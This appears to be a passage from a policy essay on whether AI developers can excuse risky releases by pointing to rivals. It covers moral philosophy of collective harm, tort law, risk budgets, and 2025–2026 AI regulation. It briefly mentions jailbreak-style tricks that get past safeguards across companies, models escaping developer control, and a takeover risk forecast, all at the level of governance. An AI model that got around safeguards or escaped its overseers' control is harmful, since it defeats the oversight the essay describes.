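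By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. He still thought that the two shooters together acted wrongly. But he no longer thought that either shot was wrong in itself, judged by all the facts. Whether to blame the shooters depends on what they had reason to believe:

- If neither knew about the other, each was trying to kill the man, and punishing each as a murderer would not be unjust.
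- If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot.
- If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, the answer depends on their motives.

A developer that releases a dangerous model without knowing about a rival's similar one is like the shooter who acts alone. It can't later excuse its decision by pointing out that the rival's model would have done the same damage. A company that encourages others to release is partly responsible for the situation it then cites as an excuse.

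Parfit thinks that if people lose nothing by holding back, even the slightest chance that enough others will join them is a reason to hold back. But developers usually do give something up, so they need a better chance than that.

### George and the keener chemist

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which someone else will do the work if one person refuses. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells it, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

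Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, Williams thought they would have to tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would advance more slowly.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out two of Williams's objections to utilitarianism. The first is that it makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. The second is that it is incompatible with integrity, because George would have to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made doing so useful. Williams thinks it matters that George himself would be doing the research.

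Anthropic's case for continuing to compete resembles the case for George taking the job, since the company says that less careful developers would otherwise lead the field. But George keeps the keener chemist out because the laboratory has only one vacancy, whereas an AI company that releases a model doesn't stop its rivals from releasing theirs. The company can claim to replace a more dangerous model only if it draws users away from that model or persuades its developer to change plans.

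Williams's point about integrity applies most directly to people. If a colleague would finish the work anyway, an engineer who believes a model is too dangerous to release is in much the same position as George. It is less clear whether a company can have convictions of this kind, apart from those of its staff and the promises it has made.

### Whether refusal only keeps one's hands clean

The obvious objection is that George would avoid doing wrong himself but leave his family and the people the weapons might kill worse off. A developer that withholds a model can face the same criticism. If the model would help hospitals and give attackers nothing new, withholding it denies patients the benefits and makes nobody safer.

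*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) defends this view. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a pointless attempt to cooperate. It holds that the others are at fault and that a moral theory that permits the act is sensible. *What Is the Point of Helping?* mentions philosophers who go further and regard these cases as merely unfortunate, much like failures to coordinate.

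Parfit's 1988 draft also gives this side some support. He imagines torture machines that are already half primed, either because other torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning has caused a short circuit. One more press has the same effect in both cases, and he thinks the moral objection to it is the same. By this reasoning, a developer judging its own release may treat the risk from a rival's model like the risk from an old textbook, and count only the risk its own model adds.

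But the 2020 post makes an exception for a group whose members all successfully follow a moral rule and together cause harm by doing so. They can't blame outsiders who ignored the rule. If four reckless companies have released their models, a fifth can fairly blame them. Its excuse is weaker if the other four released theirs for the same reason it did, because each expected the others to release anyway.

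### The chance of tipping the outcome

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) replies that people often can't know that their acts make no difference. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is therefore the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

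More generally, if one of *n* acts will trigger a harm of *B* and nobody knows which, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. Suppose ten developers plan to release similar models, and one of the releases will make a new attack practical, perhaps because that model runs on cheaper computers. If the attack causes harm of 100, each developer has a one in ten chance of triggering it, so the expected harm of each release is 10. A developer that would gain only 6 should hold back, even though its model will probably do no harm.

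This reasoning depends on not knowing where the tipping point is. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* discusses an example by the philosopher Mark Budolfson in which Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if he sells over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase won't matter, so its expected effect is close to zero.

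Hedden accepts that such knowledge can reduce the expected effect, and that people often don't condemn an act when they know that no threshold is near. But he argues that slack in a system moves the thresholds without removing them. A customer who knows only that shops throw away some unsold meat doesn't know how close a purchase is to triggering the shop's next order.

A developer may have good evidence of this kind if its model is worse than a freely available one at every dangerous task and no easier to use. A developer with only a few imprecise test scores is more like Kagan's customer, who doesn't know the count.

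### Nefsky's objection

Kagan's reply requires that some single act could trigger the harm. He admits that cases in which each act makes only an imperceptible difference are harder for his view, but argues that the requirement is met even there. Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan had not shown this. The boundary between mild and severe pain may be vague, with no exact point at which one more turn of a switch makes the victim feel worse. If so, no torturer has any chance of triggering the harm, and the expected harm of each turn is zero.

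In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not disprove his conclusion. Nefsky's objection applies more strongly to gradual AI harms, such as a decline in public trust, than to a cyberattack that either succeeds or fails.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky also doubts expected value helps when an act has only a tiny chance of mattering or can make only a tiny difference. If a developer's chance of triggering a harm of 100 were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the expected harm would fall from 10 to 0.1.

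Parfit explained in his 1984 book why a tiny chance can still matter. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days and should expect about one catastrophe. A developer may likewise be wrong to ignore a very small added risk if millions of lives are at stake, or if many companies take the same risk with every new model.

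Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a voter can make real progress towards electing a candidate even if one vote won't change the result. She therefore doesn't conclude that people may do as they like when their acts make no difference. In her view, an act can help bring about an outcome as long as the outcome is still open and could fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. A developer could therefore help to prevent a harm by withholding its model while the models needed to cause that harm are still unavailable, even if its own decision doesn't settle whether the harm happens. Once someone has published such a model for anyone to download, it is too late to help in this way.

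### How courts treat harm with several causes

In tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Under this test, a developer whose model made no difference would seem to have a complete defence, though courts make exceptions to it.

One exception is for multiple sufficient causes. Suppose two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it. Under the usual test, each person could argue that the other's fire would have burned down the house anyway, and the owner would get nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats both fires as causes. It also treats each person as a cause when three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, although any two would have been enough.

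In their policy brief on competitor clauses, Williams and colleagues apply this idea to asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, because the worker would have been exposed at the other four. Some courts would still hold all five liable. They suggest that AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to the same injury, for example by producing sexual images of someone without their consent.

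The asbestos case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) was about uncertain causation. Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, but doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos was responsible. If two employers had exposed a worker equally, for instance, neither would have been more than 50% likely to have caused the illness, so the worker couldn't have proved a case against either under the usual standard of proof.

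The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. Later, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover the full amount from any one responsible employer.

The reasoning in *Fairchild* could apply to an attack in which investigators know that a criminal used an AI model but can't tell which company made it. But the claimant would have to show that each company had materially increased the risk, so the *Fairchild* exception wouldn't cover a release that added no risk. English courts have also kept the exception narrow and may not extend it to software.

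If investigators know which model the criminal used, its developer will find it harder to argue that another model would have worked just as well. Courts generally distinguish the actual cause of an injury from an alternative that was merely available. For the same reason, the developer of a model the criminal never used would probably not be liable. A claimant suing the developer of the model that was used would still have to prove that it had been careless, and that developer could argue that the criminal's deliberate act broke the link between any carelessness and the harm.

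Competitor clauses could make a developer's legal position worse. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that adds safeguards against a danger, then weakens them because a rival has weakened its own, can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

Liability can also change what developers do in advance. Suppose the five developers must share the cost of any harm equally among those that release. If all five release, each gains 10 and pays 20, and if fewer do, each pays more. Every developer is better off not releasing, whatever the others do. Equal shares would work well here as a rule for payment, even though they are a poor measure of how much one release changes, as Parfit argued. They would work less well for a catastrophe, because the companies might be unable to pay for the damage.

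### Adding nothing and adding a little

A developer that says its model adds "little or no" risk combines two claims that call for different arguments.

| Argument | If the release adds no risk | If it adds a little |
|---|---|---|
| Glover: small harms count in proportion | Doesn't apply | Applies, especially to accidents |
| Parfit in 1984: the group's acts together cause harm | Applies, but he later withdrew it | Applies, but isn't needed |
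| Bernard Williams: people are responsible for what they themselves do | Applies | Applies |
| Kagan: an act may tip the outcome | Applies only if the developer can't be sure that it adds nothing | Applies if the added risk is a chance of triggering harm |
| Nefsky: an act can help without making a difference | Applies only while the harm is still preventable | Applies on the same condition |
| Multiple sufficient causes in tort | May apply if the model contributed to the injury | May apply on the same condition |
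| *Fairchild* | Doesn't apply | May apply if the increase in risk is material |

The case against a release that certainly adds no harm is therefore fairly weak, unless one accepts Williams's view of integrity or the principle Parfit abandoned. A fixed limit on each model, like the one for virus laboratories, is also hardest to justify for such a release if we consider only the results of that single decision.

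Developers are rarely certain that their model adds no risk. If a developer is 95% sure of this, and thinks the model would cause 100 units of harm if it is wrong, the expected harm from release is 5 units. A benefit of 10 units would still justify release. If the possible harm were 1,000 units, the expected harm would be 50, and the developer should not release the model for the same benefit.

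## How a limit on total risk could work

No single developer can control the total risk from all models. To limit that risk, governments or a group of developers would have to decide what to limit, who measures it, how to divide the limit among developers, what happens when they reach it, and how to account for developers that don't take part.

Most existing work does not divide a limit on total risk among competing developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that safety frameworks tend to judge dangers one at a time and often lack criteria for accepting several together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget, so a company that wants better coding models might allocate more of it to cyberattack risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, divides a budget among the data, hardware and models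 of a single AI system.

### What to limit

The right quantity to limit depends on the kind of harm. For disasters so large that even one is too many, such as people permanently losing control of AI, a government could limit the probability that at least one happens in a year.

Expected harm is a better measure for accidents and fraud, where each further case adds to the harm. If ten models each cause 100 serious accidents a year on average, the total averages 1,000, whether or not the models share a flaw.

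Some misuse needs only one suitable model. For this kind of misuse, a government could limit the capabilities that anyone can obtain without safeguards, for example by banning unprotected models that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon. The same rule would apply to every developer, so the government would not need to divide a limit on total risk among them.

A limit on probability or expected harm must also specify the period it covers. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), another unreviewed preprint. A cap of 1% a month allows a risk of about 11% a year from one company, or about 30% from three companies if their risks are independent. A limit of 1% a year for the whole industry would be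 far stricter.

Limits in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance on where to set one for AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Who measures the risk

According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly define acceptable risk, and developers have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough. AI has no obvious equivalent of those agencies' long experience. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which covered 166 experts, generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

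Measuring total risk also requires both companies and governments. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that companies know their models best, while governments are better placed to find out what malicious groups can do. They add that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, so somebody has to combine the companies' assessments. The assessments can only be combined if companies report them in a comparable form.

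Koessler and colleagues suggest making it harder for companies to understate their own risk by asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as obtaining a biological agent and releasing it, and combining their answers. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the final estimate.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer that grows with the likely measurement error. If estimates could be too low by a factor of three, for example, a developer with a limit of 0.1% would need an estimate of about 0.03% or lower to pass.

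### Dividing 1% among ten developers

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance of at least one catastrophe below 1% a year, and there are ten developers. If their risks are independent, the regulator can allow each developer a risk of about 0.1%, by the formula for several models. If their risks coincide fully, it can allow each developer 1%. But if it allows each developer 1% and the risks turn out to be independent, the total risk is 9.6%, as calculated earlier.

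The next table adds two cases in between, in which part of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share.

| Part of each developer's risk that all ten share | Most that each developer may run under a 1% total limit | Total risk if each developer runs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 9.6% |
| Half | 0.18% | 5.4% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.53% | 1.9% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The fair share therefore varies tenfold with the amount of overlap, which nobody can measure well because there is no record of AI catastrophes to show how often several developers fail at once. Researchers can gather indirect evidence. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a trick for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any company can respond. Testers could measure how often such tricks work on several systems, but they would learn little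 about overlap in other dangers, such as theft of model weights.

A cautious regulator could allow each developer 0.1%, however much their risks overlap. The chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the total would stay within 1%. But if the risks coincided fully, the total would be only 0.1%, and developers would have held back models that the limit was meant to allow.

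Setting the limit on expected harm avoids part of this problem. If each failure does separate damage, the expected harms add up whether or not the failures coincide, so each of ten equal developers gets a tenth of the limit. Overlap still matters if the first failure does all the damage.

### Equal shares, permits and trading

Developers' shares of the total risk need not be equal. The US once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each of 30 in a million. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The overall level hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more of one danger if it reduced another. AI developers could similarly trade shares, so that one could take more risk if another took less.

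A limit on total risk could work like an emissions cap, where a government fixes total emissions and companies need an allowance for each tonne they emit, which they can buy from others. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) contrasts this with credit programmes, which set a baseline for each company but don't cap the total, so emissions can still rise as the economy grows. Similarly, if a limit applies only to each AI model, total risk can still rise as the number of models grows.

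That paper proposes tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run models for consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a broader plan by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots and auction permits.

Computing power is much easier to measure than risk, but Koessler and colleagues call the computing used in training a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Two developers with equal computing power can have very different safeguards. Trading risk itself would be harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas a 0.1% risk may add almost nothing to the total if it overlaps with other developers' risks, or the full 0.1% if it doesn't.

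### When developers reach the limit

The simplest rule is to stop until the risk falls. Koessler and colleagues list milder responses, such as extra testing, a warning to the regulator, or a requirement to get its permission. Many industries use two risk levels. An activity may not go ahead above the upper level, and between the two, a company has to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the limit on total risk were 1%, a regulator could start demanding more safeguards at 0.5%, before anyone had to stop.

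Bank regulation provides a model for acting early. Under rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast across the economy. Mehta proposes similar buffers for AI systems that companies use internally. Safeguards would tighten when capabilities advance quickly across the industry, and companies whose failure would do the most damage would face stricter rules.

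Mehta's main measure multiplies the amount of computing used to train a model by scores for the model's autonomy and reach, both relative to the most advanced or widely used systems. Mehta sees it as an advantage that these scores adjust as the industry changes. But if every model became more autonomous at the same pace, the autonomy scores would stay the same, so a regulator couldn't rely on them to enforce an absolute limit.

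Pausing development may also fail to bring risk back down. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of developing a stronger one, and a pause removes only the second. A published open-weight model will use up part of the budget in later years, so the regulator should count those years before allowing its release.

Gan also shows that a strict limit can conflict with a promise to keep delays short. In his scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, without any safety research the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. Closing that gap would take at least 17 months, even if a company used all its computing power for safety. Gan allows 30 months for all of development, including a year's delay, because a rival might overtake the company after that. If safety research were only half as productive as he assumes,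 no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline. His numbers aren't measurements, but a government would need to decide in advance which of the two to give up if it couldn't keep both.

### Developers outside the scheme

Suppose developers outside the scheme create a risk of 0.6% a year. If the 1% limit covers everyone, the ten members have about 0.4% left to share, or 0.04% each. If the outsiders' risk alone exceeds the limit, the members can't meet it even by shutting down. The regulator could instead count only the members' risk. That rule would be easier to follow, but it would no longer limit total risk.

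A fair answer depends on the kind of harm. Members can still prevent accidents that harm their own users, so an outsider's carelessness is no reason to relax the members' limits. But cutting the members' shares may do little to prevent misuse that an outsider's open-weight model already enables. In that case, the regulator would do better to strengthen society's defences and reserve the members' limits for capabilities that nobody has yet released.

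When a project may significantly affect a protected site, the European Union's Habitats Directive already requires authorities to assess its effects together with those of other plans and projects. They may normally approve the project only if they are certain that it won't damage the site, so a farm can't get permission merely because its own pollution is small.

Such a budget is hard to run, as the Netherlands found with nitrogen emissions. From 2015 it issued permits for new emissions partly because it expected reductions later. In 2019 its highest administrative court rejected this approach because the reductions were not certain enough, and thousands of projects stalled. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by approving a model because it expects better defences in future.

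### Comparing the instruments

A risk budget is only one way to control total risk. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Instrument | Effect on total risk | What the regulator or court must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum standard | Lowers the risk from each model | Which safeguards work | The total can grow with the number of models |
| Risk budget | Caps the total, if the estimates are right | Each developer's risk, and how far the risks overlap | Both are hard to measure |
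| Charge on expected harm | Makes risk expensive, without fixing the total | The probability and cost of harm | Companies may pay and carry on |
| Liability | Encourages care in advance | Who caused the harm, after it has happened | Comes too late for a catastrophe |
| Threshold that binds once enough developers join | Depends on who joins | Who has joined and whether they comply | A few holdouts may block it |

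The European transport rule that new systems be no more dangerous than existing ones is a strong minimum standard. If a regulator applied it to AI, total risk could still rise, just as deaths can rise on a growing railway even if every new line meets the standard. The rail version requires a new system to be at least as safe overall, so a lower risk of fire can offset a higher risk of collision. That makes sense for deaths on one railway, but it is harder to justify accepting less protection against biological weapons in exchange for more protection against fraud.

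A flexible budget would let a company choose the cheapest way to reduce its risk, which could encourage it to invent better safeguards. But this only works if it's possible to tell how much each safeguard helps. Caputo and colleagues think mandatory safeguards may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint marked preliminary and incomplete, compares several rules in a theoretical model with two companies. A well-chosen minimum standard leads both companies to release at the best time for society. A compulsory waiting period makes matters worse, because each company submits an unfinished AI model early to keep its place in the queue and can't improve it while waiting. This result assumes that AI models always become safer as they improve. An AI model that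 gets better at writing cyberattacks may become more dangerous instead, so the finding supports safety tests more than it supports leaving companies to decide when a model is ready.

Under a charge on expected harm, a developer with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage would pay $10 billion a year. The regulator would have to charge each developer for a share of the total harm rather than for the harm its release adds. In the earlier example of five developers and one harm of 100, each release adds nothing once the other four developers have released, so a charge on added harm would be zero for all five.

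Even a correct charge would not end the race to be first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also an unreviewed preprint, models companies that compete for the lead while each bears only part of the danger it adds. If racing at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, his figures imply that making each company bear all the danger it adds would close about 60% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If that chance were 25%, it would close about 80%. Qi also finds that a charge needs a minimum standard alongside it. If a small increase in total risk could be disastrous, a fixed limit is safer than a charge, because a regulator that sets the charge too low learns of the mistake only from how companies respond.

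Liability requires no estimate in advance, but someone has to prove who caused the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay ordinary claims. According to the paper, these developers are unlikely to be liable under current rules for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because the causes are so hard to trace. These are among the harms for which a limit on total risk would be most useful.

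Developers may fear holding back alone, so a threshold could bind only once enough of them have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties responsible for at least 55% of emissions had joined. If too few developers signed a similar agreement, those that had signed would lose nothing.

How many developers must join depends on the type of harm. If one release is enough to cause all the damage, every developer able to make such a model has to join. In the earlier example of additive harm, each of the five developers ends at −10 if all release. If three agree to hold back, they improve only to −8, while the two outsiders end at +2. An agreement that needs only three members is easier to start, but every developer would prefer to be one of the outsiders. If the agreement takes effect only when all five join, each member ends at 0 and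 nobody can gain by staying out, but a single refusal stops it.

### False precision, incumbents and lost benefits

Critics can reasonably object that a 1% limit implies more precision than anyone has. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% over an 18-month full-speed period. Another forecasting group, Samotsvety, gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, but the same developer could pass or fail depending on whom the regulator asked.

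A limit of 1% might also be impossible to meet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, estimated that the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks would be above 5% even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Spread over ten years, 5% would be about 0.5% a year for each risk, so a few of them could use up the limit.

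Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, even though they don't state a number. An explicit limit at least lets others challenge the decision. But because the estimates differ so much, a regulator would have a firmer basis for requiring particular safeguards when a model reaches particular capabilities than for closing a company because its estimate was 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

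A budget could also protect established companies. If the regulator based shares on past activity, newcomers would have to buy theirs from competitors, while an auction would favour whoever had the most money. If shares were equal, doubling the number of developers from ten to twenty would halve each share, so existing companies would have a reason to keep others out. The regulator could reserve shares for newcomers, and Mehta would spare small and open-source projects the heaviest requirements. In both Gan's and Qi's models of the race, companies rush more when there are more competitors, so fewer developers might mean less risk. That is a weak reason to let established companies design the rules, since they would profit from having fewer competitors.

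Limiting total risk could mean losing large benefits. One plan in Gan's paper on risk ceilings cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get no AI services from the company for the first two and a half years. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value of those services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his main scenario, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss gives up only 4.1% of that value.

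Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider such losses eventually, but to concentrate on harm until benefits are easier to measure. Focusing on harm is easier to defend for a few extreme dangers than for every risk from AI. A rule against unprotected models that can help build biological weapons would not affect most products, but a limit on total expected harm could restrict a medical model that saves more people than it injures.

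## What has been agreed or legislated so far

None of the main laws, codes and pledges in place by December 2026 limits total risk, but some make it harder for a developer to lower its safeguards in response to a rival doing so.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but the Act's duties apply either way. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. The drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

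A company that signs defines levels of risk for each danger, mainly by what a model can do. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. It also has to justify its judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office.

The chapter neither contains nor bans a general competitor clause. It covers risks "stemming from the model" without naming a baseline, so a company could argue that its model creates little risk because a rival's would do the same damage. But the company would have to make that argument to the AI Office and explain why the risk was acceptable.

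The chapter also often requires measures to be at least "state of the art". Because it defines this as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept, one careless rival doesn't lower the standard.

Protection against theft is the exception. The chapter doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is marginal reasoning, since a thief would gain little from a model worse than one anyone can download. The exemption is narrower than most competitor clauses because a rival's badly protected closed model doesn't trigger it.

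But the chapter doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology. The exemption also widens with every stronger open-weight release. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, as government tests suggest, a company could be free to drop this protection within a year of finishing a model.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

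The chapter also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each danger, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

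A company whose model qualifies can skip outside evaluation for that danger. If the model qualifies for every danger, the company can also stop updating its report every six months.

The rules for choosing a reference model prevent some of the mistakes a company can make when it judges a rival's model. The company needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its capabilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes a company has this for its own models, and for any other model if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. For a rival's closed model, the company would have to justify its claim to know enough and leave a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. The reference model must also have been through the full assessment or been on the market before the chapter came out, and the company must have no reason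 to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

Risk creep is still possible, because a company may ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The requirement for a full assessment should limit this. A model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't had one, so the company couldn't use it as the reference for the next model.

The AI Office is in a better position than any developer to estimate total risk, since it receives reports from every company that signs the code. These companies also have to tell it about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that makes powerful models much cheaper. But the chapter doesn't require anyone to add up the risks. When the drafters finished the code, they warned that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends in advanced AI, and they recommended creating a team to do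 so.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework already allows the developer to reduce safeguards in response to a competitor, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the developer can do so and still be following its framework. The law therefore makes reductions in safeguards more visible but doesn't prevent them.

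SB 53 uses a pre-AI baseline in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law covers. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists Illinois, California and New York as states that have enacted safeguards. Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports apply to each developer separately. They could help a government estimate total risk, but they don't limit it.

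### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state rules. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft covers a developer only if its models are very large and it meets one of two yearly financial tests: AI earnings above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion.

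These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each company regularly and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

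The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This test applies to one model at a time. If ten companies each added a small risk, their models might all fall below the threshold, however large the combined risk. A company could also argue that halting its model would be pointless because an open-weight model already enables the same attack. The reported terms don't settle whether a judge should accept this argument.

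Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill wouldn't let the government act against AI-powered fraud. Such fraud is a clear case of additive harm.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer. He said the main differences are that Anthropic's draft gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Rule-making power matters most for competitor clauses, because an agency could use it to set a minimum standard that applied regardless of what rivals did.

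Bullock adds that the weaker powers may be justified, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The draft would stop every agency except the Commerce Department from seeking a suspension.

The draft also sets no limit on the pace of AI development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that some of the company's ideas on this were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft bill sets the starting point for negotiation, so circulating one that asked for so little was a mistake. By late November, Amodei was calling for legally required precautions.

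### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the controls work, brings in an outside auditor, and makes an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

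The companies promise to do this whether or not the law requires it, and none made its promise conditional on what its rivals do. But the accord doesn't say how strict the controls must be, so two companies could comply while using very different safeguards, and either could weaken its own while keeping all four layers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law and doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

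*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could become more useful, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Altman has cited this promise as a reason to discuss common limits.

### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Two months before the accord, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They don't ask any company to slow down yet, and their signatures don't bind their employers.

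Some signatories wanted to go further. OpenAI's Leo Gao, for example, compared a rapid acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. One was outside evaluators, which Anthropic accepted on its own. Another was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Common standards would address the incentive to copy a careless rival. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The essay's outline of the plan doesn't set a maximum rate of progress, and no rival has committed to one.

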